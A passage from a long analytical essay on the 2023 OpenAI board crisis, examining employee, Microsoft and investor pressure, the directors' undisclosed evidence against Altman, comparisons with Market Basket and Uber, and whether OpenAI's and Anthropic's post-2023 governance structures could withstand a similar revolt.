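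A threat can be credible even if the people making it would much rather not carry it out, as long as they would do so if the board refused. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for everyone to leave and join Microsoft's competitors. At trial he said, "We wanted to hang on to the band", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft therefore preferred to have Altman back at OpenAI, then to have the team at Microsoft, and only then to see it scattered. Once the directors had ruled out Altman's return, Microsoft would have had good reason to honour its offer to hire the team.

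The Stratechery newsletter's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* called the transfer of OpenAI's staff "a phenomenal outcome for Microsoft", which already held a perpetual licence to OpenAI's technology. If the licence was as broad as that implies, Microsoft would have avoided much of the rebuilding. This weakens the argument that Microsoft needed OpenAI too much to let its staff leave, although Microsoft would still have faced a difficult few months.

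### The share sale

Altman's dismissal interrupted a tender offer that would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its $29 billion valuation in the previous offer, in April. Fortune (2023) reported the following Monday that the deal would probably fall apart without Altman.

According to Sohail's summary, base salaries at OpenAI typically started at about $300,000, with an equity package worth $2 million over four years. Suppose an employee received that package when the company was worth $29 billion, and its value rose in line with the company's. At $86 billion, the package would be worth about $5.9 million. After one year she would have earned a quarter of it, or about $1.5 million, five times her annual salary. If the rules of the sale let her sell all of that, Altman's dismissal threatened to cost her the money within weeks. A colleague who had joined that autumn would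 have had little or nothing to sell, while an early employee might have had many times more than she did.

The share sale explains why people signed, but it explains less fully why they would have left. If the board had refused to reinstate Altman and the sale had collapsed, employees would have lost that money whether they stayed or resigned. Their choice would then have been between a damaged OpenAI, where their shares might recover one day, and a job at Microsoft. Moving was clearly better if Microsoft replaced the shares they had not yet earned, but if it matched only their salaries, staying for a few months to see what happened might have been sensible.

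The seriousness of the threat depended a good deal on whether employees believed Microsoft would make up their lost equity. One employee told Business Insider that this was unlikely. Microsoft had estimated that it would cost $25 billion, which suggests that the employee was too pessimistic. But employees would have acted on what they believed, at least until they saw an offer in writing.

### What investors could do without a vote

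The investors who would have bought the shares could also decide not to, which let them put pressure on the board through the staff without having a vote or persuading any director. Thrive Capital, the venture capital firm leading the sale, also led the investors' efforts to bring Altman back. If employees thought the buyers would withdraw unless Altman returned, they had a financial reason to demand his return. The pressure from people whom *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls superstakeholders therefore came partly from the investors.

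Existing investors could also write down the value of their stakes without anyone's permission. A write-down would have led employees and future investors to believe the shares were worth much less and made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, though it would not have taken money from the company.

Their threat to sue was weaker. One person at a venture fund told the Financial Times that legal action "could come as soon as tomorrow" but did not say what form it would take. Fortune also found it unclear what a suit would allege, and noted that the investors who had bought in April had "limited leverage at the company and no actual control". A suit could have been expensive, slow and stressful for the directors, but a court was unlikely to order a nonprofit to rehire its chief executive within a few days.

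Microsoft had somewhat more power than the others. According to GeekWire, an internal OpenAI memo from 2019 gave Microsoft an effective veto over "Major Decisions" such as a merger, a dissolution or a change to the company's structure. If those rights still applied in the same form in 2023, Microsoft could have used them to obstruct a merger with Anthropic, but not to reinstate Altman. Nadella testified at trial that Microsoft could have done nothing if OpenAI had ignored its recommendations for the new board.

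Microsoft and the other investors had somewhat different interests. If the team had moved to Microsoft, Microsoft would still have had the researchers and the licence, while the venture capital firms would have held shares in a company with few employees. Microsoft's offer gave the other investors a stronger reason to push for Altman's return to OpenAI and made his return look like a compromise.

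### A later test at Inflection

Four months later, in March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of another AI company, the start-up Inflection. They included two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, whom Microsoft hired to run a new division called Microsoft AI. Suleyman had been one of the rivals trying to recruit OpenAI's staff during the crisis, posting "Come run with us!"

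According to press reports, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors. The company continued under a new chief executive and focused on business customers. Britain's competition regulator cleared the arrangement that September, several months after the staff had moved.

This shows that Microsoft was willing and able to absorb a whole research team by hiring it, without buying the company. It also suggests that regulators probably would not have stopped OpenAI's employees from moving in the first few weeks, although they might have challenged the move later.

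But the Inflection deal was much easier than moving OpenAI's staff would have been. OpenAI had about eleven times as many employees, and Microsoft's estimate of the cost was nearly 40 times what it reportedly paid Inflection. Inflection's leaders had agreed to the transfer, so the two companies could settle the licence, the payment and the departures together. OpenAI's directors would have opposed a transfer, and hundreds of people would have needed contracts, visas and computers at short notice. The Inflection deal is good evidence that Microsoft could have moved OpenAI's 70 most important researchers, but weaker evidence that it could have moved all 770 employees quickly.

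### If the board had waited another week

If the directors had refused to settle on Tuesday 21 November and held out for another week, over Thanksgiving, pressure from the investors would probably have changed least. The investors might have sued, but a court was unlikely to decide the case in that time. The buyers might have cancelled the share sale, which would have hurt the staff but also used up the investors' best threat. The investors would then have had little left to withhold, unless they offered to revive the sale if Altman returned.

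Pressure from Microsoft would probably have grown. It could have registered its subsidiary as early as Monday and spent the week turning a verbal assurance into written offers, starting with the people it wanted most. The delay would also have hurt Microsoft, because its customers needed to know whether OpenAI's models would keep working. The Irish Times reported that on Monday OpenAI's customers were already approaching its rivals Anthropic and Cohere. Microsoft might therefore have urged Altman to accept a board he liked less. But Nadella had said publicly that he would back Altman wherever he worked, so waiting a week was more likely to win the directors better terms than to keep Altman out.

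The staff would probably have split. OpenAI's managers were already asking them to wait. On Monday night Anna Makanju, the vice president of global affairs, wrote in a memo that the talks could "drag out" and that there was a plan. Many would have waited, especially those who were on visas, disliked Microsoft or wanted to see a written offer. After a week, it might well have been clear that several hundred of the 747 signatories were not ready to leave "imminently".

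The threat was more credible from the senior researchers. Some had resigned within hours of the dismissal, before Microsoft had offered them anything, and senior researchers would have been the first to receive written offers. If 50 or 100 people had left that week, including those who led work on the main models, colleagues who were waiting to decide would have had much less reason to stay. It seems more likely than not that many of those who threatened to leave would have stayed, but that the board would still have lost the employees it most needed. To keep those employees, the directors would have had to give them a reason to stay that week, and had not yet told them why Altman was dismissed.

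## Whether preparation and explanation would have changed the reaction

By the Friday of the dismissal, the directors had plenty of evidence they could have shared with the staff, including a 52-page memo of complaints backed by screenshots, but they kept it private. Much of it has since come out in depositions from 2025 and in testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in 2026, so it is now easier to guess what employees would have read if the directors had published it, and whether fewer of them would have signed the letter.

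Sworn testimony is the best source for this, though the witnesses were recalling chaotic events about two years later and had reputations to protect. Press accounts based on unnamed sources are weaker, and the testimony has corrected at least one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer when Altman was fired, but he said under oath that he had expected indifference. That helps explain the board's silence after the firing, since Sutskever would have seen little need to prepare a case.

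### What the directors knew

According to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Toner traced the dismissal to when Sutskever got in touch to confide his worries about Altman. Sutskever then discussed them with the three outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He responded with a memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he thought dismissal was the right response. He also wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman, which Musk's lawyers had still not received when they questioned him.

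The outside directors had complaints of their own. In deposition extracts that Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published before the trial, McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision:

- Altman had dragged his feet over adding an expert in AI safety to the board.
- He had told the directors that a safety board had approved three enhancements to OpenAI's GPT-4 model.
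- He had not disclosed that a test of GPT-4 in India went ahead without that safety board's review.
- He had not told the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He had allegedly claimed that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He had allegedly claimed that OpenAI's legal department had said a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review.

A lawyer put these to McCauley one at a time and she said yes to each, so the wording is mostly the lawyer's. Toner described other incidents in her own words. She said the directors had learned only through D'Angelo's enquiries that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up fund, although he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest. She also said Altman had suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's political campaign while expecting Hurd to rejoin the board. He dropped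 the idea after she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

The directors had seen much of this themselves. They knew nobody had warned them about ChatGPT, they had discussed the Hurd donation with Altman, and McCauley knew what she had and hadn't said about Toner. They learned of other incidents from Murati and Sutskever. A public case based on the directors' own experience would have been much harder to dispute than one based on the memo.

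Toner testified that the board acted on a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause. A pattern can justify losing trust in someone, but it is hard to explain to people who haven't experienced it. An engineer who read that the board had learned of ChatGPT from social media might well have thought this was a poor reason to dismiss Altman, who had run the company during its greatest success.

### What went unchecked

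Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Murati, and he testified that he fully believed what she told him. The memo repeated an account of why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up programme he once ran. Murati had apparently heard it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. He also passed on Murati's story about how Brockman had left Stripe, and did not ask Brockman about it. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the colleagues he named, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him.

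The memo suggested people the directors might want to talk to. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up, and he did not recall discussing it with the other directors. But he could speak only for himself, and the outside directors did more than read his memo. According to Field, Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever said had "materially advanced" concerns the board already had, and that the directors had talked to Murati directly.

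There are reasons to be careful with Sutskever's criticism of the process. He told the lawyers that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that the company was probably paying his legal fees. And OpenAI's lawyer drew out most of his admissions about what he had failed to check. But the admissions were damaging to him, and he had little reason to invent them.

Secrecy explains some of the gaps. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions disappear. If the directors had interviewed everyone the memo mentioned, half a dozen senior people would have known that Altman's job was in question. The directors probably could not have tested the evidence well before the vote and still kept their plans secret. Microsoft also heard nothing in advance, and Nadella had to be pulled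 out of a meeting to learn the news, according to The Wealth Advisor.

The directors could have placed Altman on leave, hired an outside law firm, and decided a few weeks later whether to dismiss him. This would have let them question Lightcap, Kwon and the others openly. It would also have changed what the staff were arguing about, since it is easier to ask employees to wait for a report than to accept a final decision on trust. Shear promised an investigation when he took over on the Sunday night, but the board had already announced its conclusion twice.

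Putting Altman on leave during an investigation would have carried risks. He would still have spent the weekend calling investors and colleagues, and he would have had a plausible way to return. The investigation might also have found less than the directors expected. But if they weren't willing to take that last risk, it is hard to see why employees should have trusted their judgment without an investigation.

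### Altman's answer and the WilmerHale review

Altman disputes how the directors described him. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that when Musk's lawyer asked him in court whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", and that he acknowledged having heard people call him deceptive. OpenAI has also contested some of the incidents. Taylor and Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied to Toner and McCauley in The Economist in 2024 that ChatGPT was launched as a research project, using a model that had already been available for months. On that view, the decision the board missed did not look momentous at the time, because hardly anyone at OpenAI foresaw how popular the chatbot would become.

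The closest thing to an official verdict is a review of the dismissal by WilmerHale, a law firm hired by Taylor and Summers. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. After conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing more than 30,000 documents, the lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

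The summary gives both sides some support. "Did not mandate" is an easy standard for Altman to meet, since boards are hardly ever obliged to dismiss a chief executive, and a breakdown of trust is a common and sufficient reason for doing so. The summary was more critical of the process. It said the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not anticipated that their decision would destabilise the company. Sutskever's later testimony supports most of these criticisms.

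The review's credibility depends partly on who commissioned it. McCauley testified that she had worried about Taylor's ability to make disinterested decisions about Altman, who had earlier proposed him for the board. Taylor had apparently mentioned his many connections to Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him. Sutskever, however, said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. Zilis told the court that her greatest concern was that the firm had not told the public what really happened, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She works for one of Musk's companies and has children with him, so she was hardly neutral, but OpenAI did publish only a short summary, and employees still couldn't judge the evidence for themselves.

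### What employees heard instead

On the Friday, the only explanation employees had was one sentence about Altman's lack of candour, and Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting without giving particulars. On the Saturday, executives told them in an internal memo, which Axios obtained, that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance. The executives presumably meant to reassure people, but they also ruled out the explanations that would most easily have justified such a sudden step, and what remained sounded like a quarrel.

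In its second statement, on Sunday, the board went a little further and said that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined the directors' ability to supervise the company. That was a fair summary of what the directors have since said under oath, but the board still gave no example.

Altman's supporters gave a simpler account. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup". She did not claim to have heard any of the calls herself, but the reports fit what is known about the weekend. Such calls would have done the directors a lot of harm, because people who first hear an event described as a coup will read a vague official statement as confirmation.

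### Would Murati have stood by it?

A case based on the memo needed Murati's support, because so much of the evidence came from her. She had also been critical of Altman for some time. In a September 2022 document, which she apparently gave directly to him, she complained of constant panic, shifting priorities and decisions made behind her back. She stood by those criticisms in her deposition and, according to Khaleej Times, testified that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

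Toner blamed Murati for much of what went wrong. She testified that Murati had not wanted to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, and had not seen that her support would do this. Toner said Murati was waiting to see "which way the wind would blow" and had not understood that "she was the wind". Toner also said Murati was passive after the dismissal and had no interest in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had helped cause it.

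Murati gave the court a different explanation, saying that the board had not followed a trustworthy process or been open about its reasons. She said her complaints about Altman were "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to lead better, not to leave. Both accounts could be largely true. Murati may have thought she was helping the directors supervise Altman while they thought she was helping them remove him, and each side then waited for the other to justify the result.

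Her messages suggest that more information would not have been enough to win her support. Early on the Monday she told Altman that the directors had taken her through all their reasons and explained why he could not be chief executive. In the same exchange she said she hoped Nadella could help undo their decision. Later that morning she told Microsoft's Kevin Scott that the board was close to resigning and that Sutskever had signed "our petition". She might have exaggerated her loyalty to Altman because he could soon have been her boss again, but she took the same position with Microsoft.

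Early publication might have made it harder for Murati to switch sides. If employees had learned on Friday that their new chief executive had supplied the screenshots, she would have had to defend the evidence or explain why she had collected it. But she could also have resigned immediately and accused the directors of misusing confidential complaints. The memo alleged that Altman had subtly retaliated against her for giving feedback, so the directors knew that exposing her might harm her. Naming her without her consent would have been unfair as well as risky, and she would probably have refused if asked.

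### Publishing the evidence on the first day

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* that the move against Altman would have worked, and Murati could have become chief executive, if the people behind it had been open about their reasons from the start and otherwise carried out the plan well. He thinks the move failed because the board refused to explain itself and Murati refused to support the board.

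Suppose the directors had published their evidence at noon on Friday and everything else had stayed the same. Releasing the whole memo would have been a mistake, because its unverified stories would have given Altman something to refute, and one false claim could have discredited the true ones. The claim about GPT-4 Turbo, for example, depended on what Kwon had told Altman. Murati testified that she had confirmed with Kwon that his account and Altman's didn't match. But Kwon was soon working for Altman's return, and the directors could not have known how he would answer a journalist on Friday afternoon.

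The memo might also have made the dismissal look personal. One of its complaints was that Altman had set Pachocki against Sutskever by telling them conflicting things about how the company would be run. According to press accounts, Altman had reduced Sutskever's role that October. Although Pachocki knew the episode first-hand, he resigned in support of Altman within hours of the dismissal. Employees could easily have concluded that Sutskever had lost an argument about his own position and taken it to the board.

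A short statement would have been better. The directors could have described four or five incidents they had witnessed or could document, announced an outside investigation, and said when it would report. Preparing this would have taken little more than a few days with a lawyer.

The board could legally have disclosed more than it did. Truth is a defence to defamation, and a public figure like Altman would have had to show that the directors knew a statement was false or had serious doubts about its truth. California also protects some statements made without malice to people who share an interest in the subject. That protection might have covered a message to staff better than a post on OpenAI's website. It was therefore fairly safe for the directors to describe incidents they had witnessed, but not to repeat the second-hand stories about Y Combinator and Stripe. Altman could still have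 sued, and a careful lawyer would have warned the directors of that.

Confidentiality was a bigger obstacle. The directors had obtained private messages from people who had not agreed to publication, and they needed those people to keep working at OpenAI. Some incidents also involved Microsoft, which was represented on the safety board that had supposedly been bypassed in India. Publishing that example might have annoyed Microsoft, the partner whose support the directors most needed. A public accusation of dishonesty would also have been hard to withdraw, and by Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's possible return.

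Better preparation and explanation would have affected employees differently depending on why they signed the letter. Employees complained in it about the process, and those who signed for that reason might have waited for an investigation if the directors had promised one. Those worried about the share sale had less reason to wait, since buyers could still have withdrawn however well the directors explained themselves. Those who feared the company would collapse might have signed even if they believed the directors' explanation.

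Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, is an example. According to a press report that SarkariForms reposted, she told the jury that she had signed because she thought employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She wasn't vouching for Altman's honesty, and evidence against him would not have addressed her fear about Microsoft.

Sutskever had written the memo, and he testified in 2025 that he had learned no facts since then that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo incident. He withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. Sutskever and Murati knew the evidence best, and both signed the letter. Employees who read a summary of the same evidence would probably not have supported the dismissal more firmly.

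Sutskever and Murati signed the employee letter when the company already seemed to be falling apart, and a good explanation on Friday might have kept it from reaching that point. If the board had promised an investigation, some of the people who announced their resignations on Sunday night might have stayed a few more days. Microsoft would have had a weaker reason to offer everyone jobs by Monday, and investors might have hesitated to campaign for a CEO accused of misleading his board.

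A short, well-checked statement would probably have reduced the number of early signatures and given the directors more time, especially before Microsoft made its offer. It seems less likely that it would have kept Pachocki and the other senior researchers, who already knew Altman well and left before anyone had offered them a job. The directors would have had a better chance of holding out, but probably still below 50%.

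### After the evidence came out

If the directors' evidence could have changed the outcome in 2023, we might expect it to have changed employees' minds when it came out later. Toner described some of it publicly in May 2024, Sutskever's deposition became public in late 2025, and the jury heard the rest in 2026. Employees did not then revolt against Altman as they had against the board. Murati testified that the problems with him continued after his return, yet she stayed for most of a year.

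At least one senior employee defended Altman. Mowshowitz quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote that people were willing to believe extreme things about Altman and that he was "no more flawed than anyone". Achiam had recently criticised some of OpenAI's legal tactics in public, so he was willing to disagree with the company. But he is one person, and nobody has published a reliable survey of what employees think.

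The calm that followed is also a poor test of what disclosure would have done in November 2023. The evidence came out piece by piece over two and a half years. Many who signed the letter had left by then, and those who remained owned shares in a company worth about ten times as much. Some of the people who cared most about the board's concerns had also left. Campbell left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team, and she said about half the team had left rather than move to other jobs there. Employees in 2026 also weren't choosing between Altman and a successor, because no board had offered them one.

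The verdict in Musk's lawsuit didn't settle whether Altman had misled his directors. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted that finding and dismissed his claims.

### Revolts at Market Basket and Uber

Two other American companies offer some evidence about preparation, because each removed a chief executive whom many employees wanted to keep. Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, removed the same chief executive twice.

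In June 2014 the board of Market Basket, a supermarket chain, dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas, whose family owned the company. A rival branch of the family, led by his cousin Arthur S. Demoulas, held just over half the shares and supported the decision. The board had two chief executives ready to take over, but both came from outside the company. Warehouse workers and drivers stopped deliveries, thousands of employees attended rallies, and customers shopped elsewhere until many shelves were empty. The company dismissed several of the organisers, which made the protests larger. After about six weeks, Arthur S. and his relatives agreed to sell their shares to Arthur T. for roughly $1.5 billion, and he returned.

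The Market Basket case counts against the idea that employees need good outside offers to defeat a board. Nobody had offered to hire the company's 25,000 workers, and most of them would have been easier to replace than an AI researcher. They won by refusing to work while customers refused to buy, and a supermarket with empty shelves loses money very quickly. They also had a leader who could raise enough money to buy out the owners, so the directors' side could give in and sell at a good price.

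The board prepared differently in 2025, when Arthur T. was in a dispute with his sisters, who together held a majority of the shares. In May the directors put him on paid leave, along with two of his children and several senior managers, and hired a law firm to investigate. They said he had resisted their oversight and begun planning a work stoppage, which he denied. They also told employees and customers that they had no plans to sell the company or change its prices or bonuses. In July the company dismissed two of the suspended managers, who had helped lead the 2014 protests. After mediation failed, the board dismissed Arthur T. in September.

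Some employees and customers protested, but the general walkout of 2014 did not happen again, and the stores kept trading. The board also asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to confirm that the dismissal was valid. That lawsuit concerned the directors' formal power, which OpenAI's directors never lacked, so the staff's reaction is the more useful comparison.

The directors at Market Basket seem to have learned from their predecessors' defeat. They announced an investigation before a dismissal, removed the people most likely to organise a stoppage, and promised workers that their own conditions would stay the same. OpenAI's board could have announced an investigation first and made a similar promise, but it could hardly have removed the people most likely to lead a revolt, because they were the researchers it most needed to keep.

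At Uber, by contrast, the pressure to remove Travis Kalanick came from investors. In February 2017 a former engineer, Susan Fowler, published an account of sexual harassment at the company. Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate its culture. On 13 June it published his firm's recommendations, and Kalanick went on leave. A week later five large investors, who held about 40% of the votes, demanded that he resign, and he did. More than 1,000 of Uber's roughly 14,000 employees signed a petition for him to return in an operating role, but the investors and the board appointed someone else.

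Uber had no successor ready for Kalanick, and a committee of executives ran the company for two months until Dara Khosrowshahi took over in August. Kalanick still did not return, which suggests that having a successor ready matters less when the investors agree that the chief executive should go. Employees who owned Uber shares also had little reason to think that his departure would make their shares worthless, since the company's largest investors were asking him to leave.

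| Case | Preparation | Investors or owners | Staff's outside offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Private memo, no outside inquiry, interim chief who did not support the decision | Wanted him back | A job at Microsoft for everyone | Reinstated within five days |
| Market Basket, 2014 | Two outside successors ready | Majority supported dismissal, then sold | No known group offer | Returned as owner after about two months |
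| Market Basket, 2025 | Leave first, law firm's inquiry, likely organisers suspended | Majority supported dismissal | No known group offer | Dismissed, without a general walkout |
| Uber, 2017 | Months of public investigation, leave first, no successor | Major investors demanded his resignation | No known group offer | Resigned, petition failed |

In both cases where the chief executive stayed out, he had first gone on leave while an outside law firm investigated or had just reported. That fits the argument for preparation, but the investors or owners also supported his removal both times, so we can't tell how much the preparation contributed. Owners' support was not enough on its own at Market Basket in 2014, and the contrast with 2025 is probably the best evidence here that preparation helps. But eleven years had passed, a different part of the family was in control, and workers may have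 been less willing to go through the same fight again.

These cases are also unrepresentative. Companies often replace chief executives without any organised protest, and petitions that employees decide not to start usually go unreported. Some boards may have avoided revolts by preparing well, and any list of revolts would leave them out.

OpenAI's directors needed to keep out a chief executive whom the investors wanted back, while the company's employees all had other jobs waiting. None of the boards that prepared better for a removal faced both pressures, so the most informative case for judging OpenAI is also missing.

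## Whether the boards built since 2023 would hold

OpenAI has rebuilt its board and corporate structure since the crisis, and Anthropic, which has an unusual structure of its own, is now publicly traded. As far as outsiders know, neither board has tried to remove its chief executive, so a forecast has to rest on what their rules allow and how pressure from staff, partners and investors has changed since 2023.

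### What OpenAI's foundation controls

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in control. Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) put the value of the foundation's shares at about $130 billion. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that this was 26% of the company. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion by the end of 2025. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits, so shareholders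 now have more to lose from a crisis.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions before agreeing not to challenge the plan in court. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, wanted to put the safety mission ahead of the company's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control and make sure it got a fair deal, according to Delaware News (2025). Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that can elect directors.

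The most unusual condition is that the company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding matters of safety and security. This would help a board that dismissed its chief executive for hiding a dangerous model, because investors who sued could not easily argue that the directors had neglected their returns.

It might not cover a dismissal like the one in 2023, though. According to WilmerHale's review, that decision was about trust in Altman, not product safety. If a court saw such a dismissal as an ordinary personnel matter, the company's directors would also have to weigh shareholders' returns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups, pointed out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it defines "safety and security". The foundation's directors are in a clearer position because they owe a duty to the mission in everything they do.

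The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can overrule management without dismissing anyone. It can require changes to a model or block its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. According to Not For Private Gain, he testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay a model twice, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no pushback. Employees are unlikely to resign together over a postponed release, so a board should find it much easier to stand by a delay than a dismissal. But since nobody resisted these delays, they show only that the committee can act when management goes along.

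### Who sits on OpenAI's board

OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight foundation directors, of whom only Altman works for OpenAI. Taylor chairs the board, and he and D'Angelo are the only members left from the board agreed in the deal that ended the crisis. The other directors include Kolter, Desmond-Hellmann and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. In 2026 OpenAI added two chief executives to the board, David Vélez of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of Bank of New York Mellon. Vince also chairs the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*.

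The attorneys general also required one more director, besides Kolter, to sit only on the foundation's board. OpenAI had not named one by September, but the foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He also joined the safety committee and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. If nobody else has left, the foundation has eleven directors and the company has nine, and Altman and eight others sit on both boards.

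The board OpenAI has built since 2023 is close to the one the governance specialists wanted after the crisis. It is larger, it has an outside chair, and several members have run big companies. In an emergency, Taylor could call Nadella or a major investor and expect to be heard.

But this board also seems less likely to dismiss Altman. Dismissing him would take at least five of the nine votes on the company's board. It might take more, because OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 and Schizer's testimony suggests that the new rules may be stricter. The foundation could instead replace the company's directors, but nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on that board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

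Not For Private Gain added that Vélez's and Vince's companies are significant OpenAI customers, and found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no sign that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about the two delays is evidence against part of that criticism, but it doesn't show whether the nonprofit could impose a decision that Altman would fight.

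### Whether a regulator could back the board

In 2023 the directors had no official on their side. Now the foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. If investors demanded that right to end a dispute, the directors could truthfully reply that they couldn't agree to that for three weeks. The 2023 crisis lasted five days, so such a delay could help them.

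However, the deal that ended the 2023 crisis would not have triggered this rule, because it left the mission and the nonprofit's powers unchanged on paper. A future board could yield in the same way without notifying anyone.

The attorneys general could still help in other ways. Members of a foundation committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, so the directors have someone to consult before a dismissal. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, both attorneys general have reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. If one of them had publicly confirmed in 2023 that the directors were acting within their duties, some employees might have waited before signing the letter.

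The attorneys general couldn't have ordered anyone to keep working, though. They are also elected politicians, who might not want to defend a decision that was driving staff away from a large local employer. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General opens by listing the jobs and tax revenue the company brings to the state.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a PBC, but it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust instead of a nonprofit parent. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, elect some of its directors, and choose their own successors, which makes them mission guardians in Fried and Reiter's sense. The trust is meant to have five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health.

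Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the sale, sets out five classes of shares, of which only Classes A and N entitle their owners to any of the company's value.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
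|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
| F | The seven founders, through a single share | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| T | The trust, through a single share | Electing and removing a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

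The founders own far less of the company than they control. The holdings that Financial Express listed add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options. At the offer price of $83, these were worth about $141 billion, or roughly 9% of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation.

The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so they would have to act through the directors they elect. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven. The trust elects three directors, and other shareholders, led by the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, to appoint or remove that person. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports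 that Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president, sits on it.

Dismissing Dario Amodei would take four votes if all seven directors took part. The trust's three directors would be one vote short, like OpenAI's three outside directors in 2023, and would need the seventh director, whose appointment the founders could have blocked. Once appointed, that director would be fairly secure, because neither the trust nor the founders could remove them acting alone.

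The rules before the listing favoured the chief executive even more. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (October 2026), the pseudonymous writer loops found that one of the trust's four seats was vacant and that the chief executive could break ties. On a plain reading, Amodei could have settled a three-to-three board split over his own dismissal.

### How stockholders can override the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it didn't publish the threshold. Before the listing, loops found no such override in the company's charter and presumed that it was in the trust agreement, which is private. Mowshowitz (2026) read the October filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

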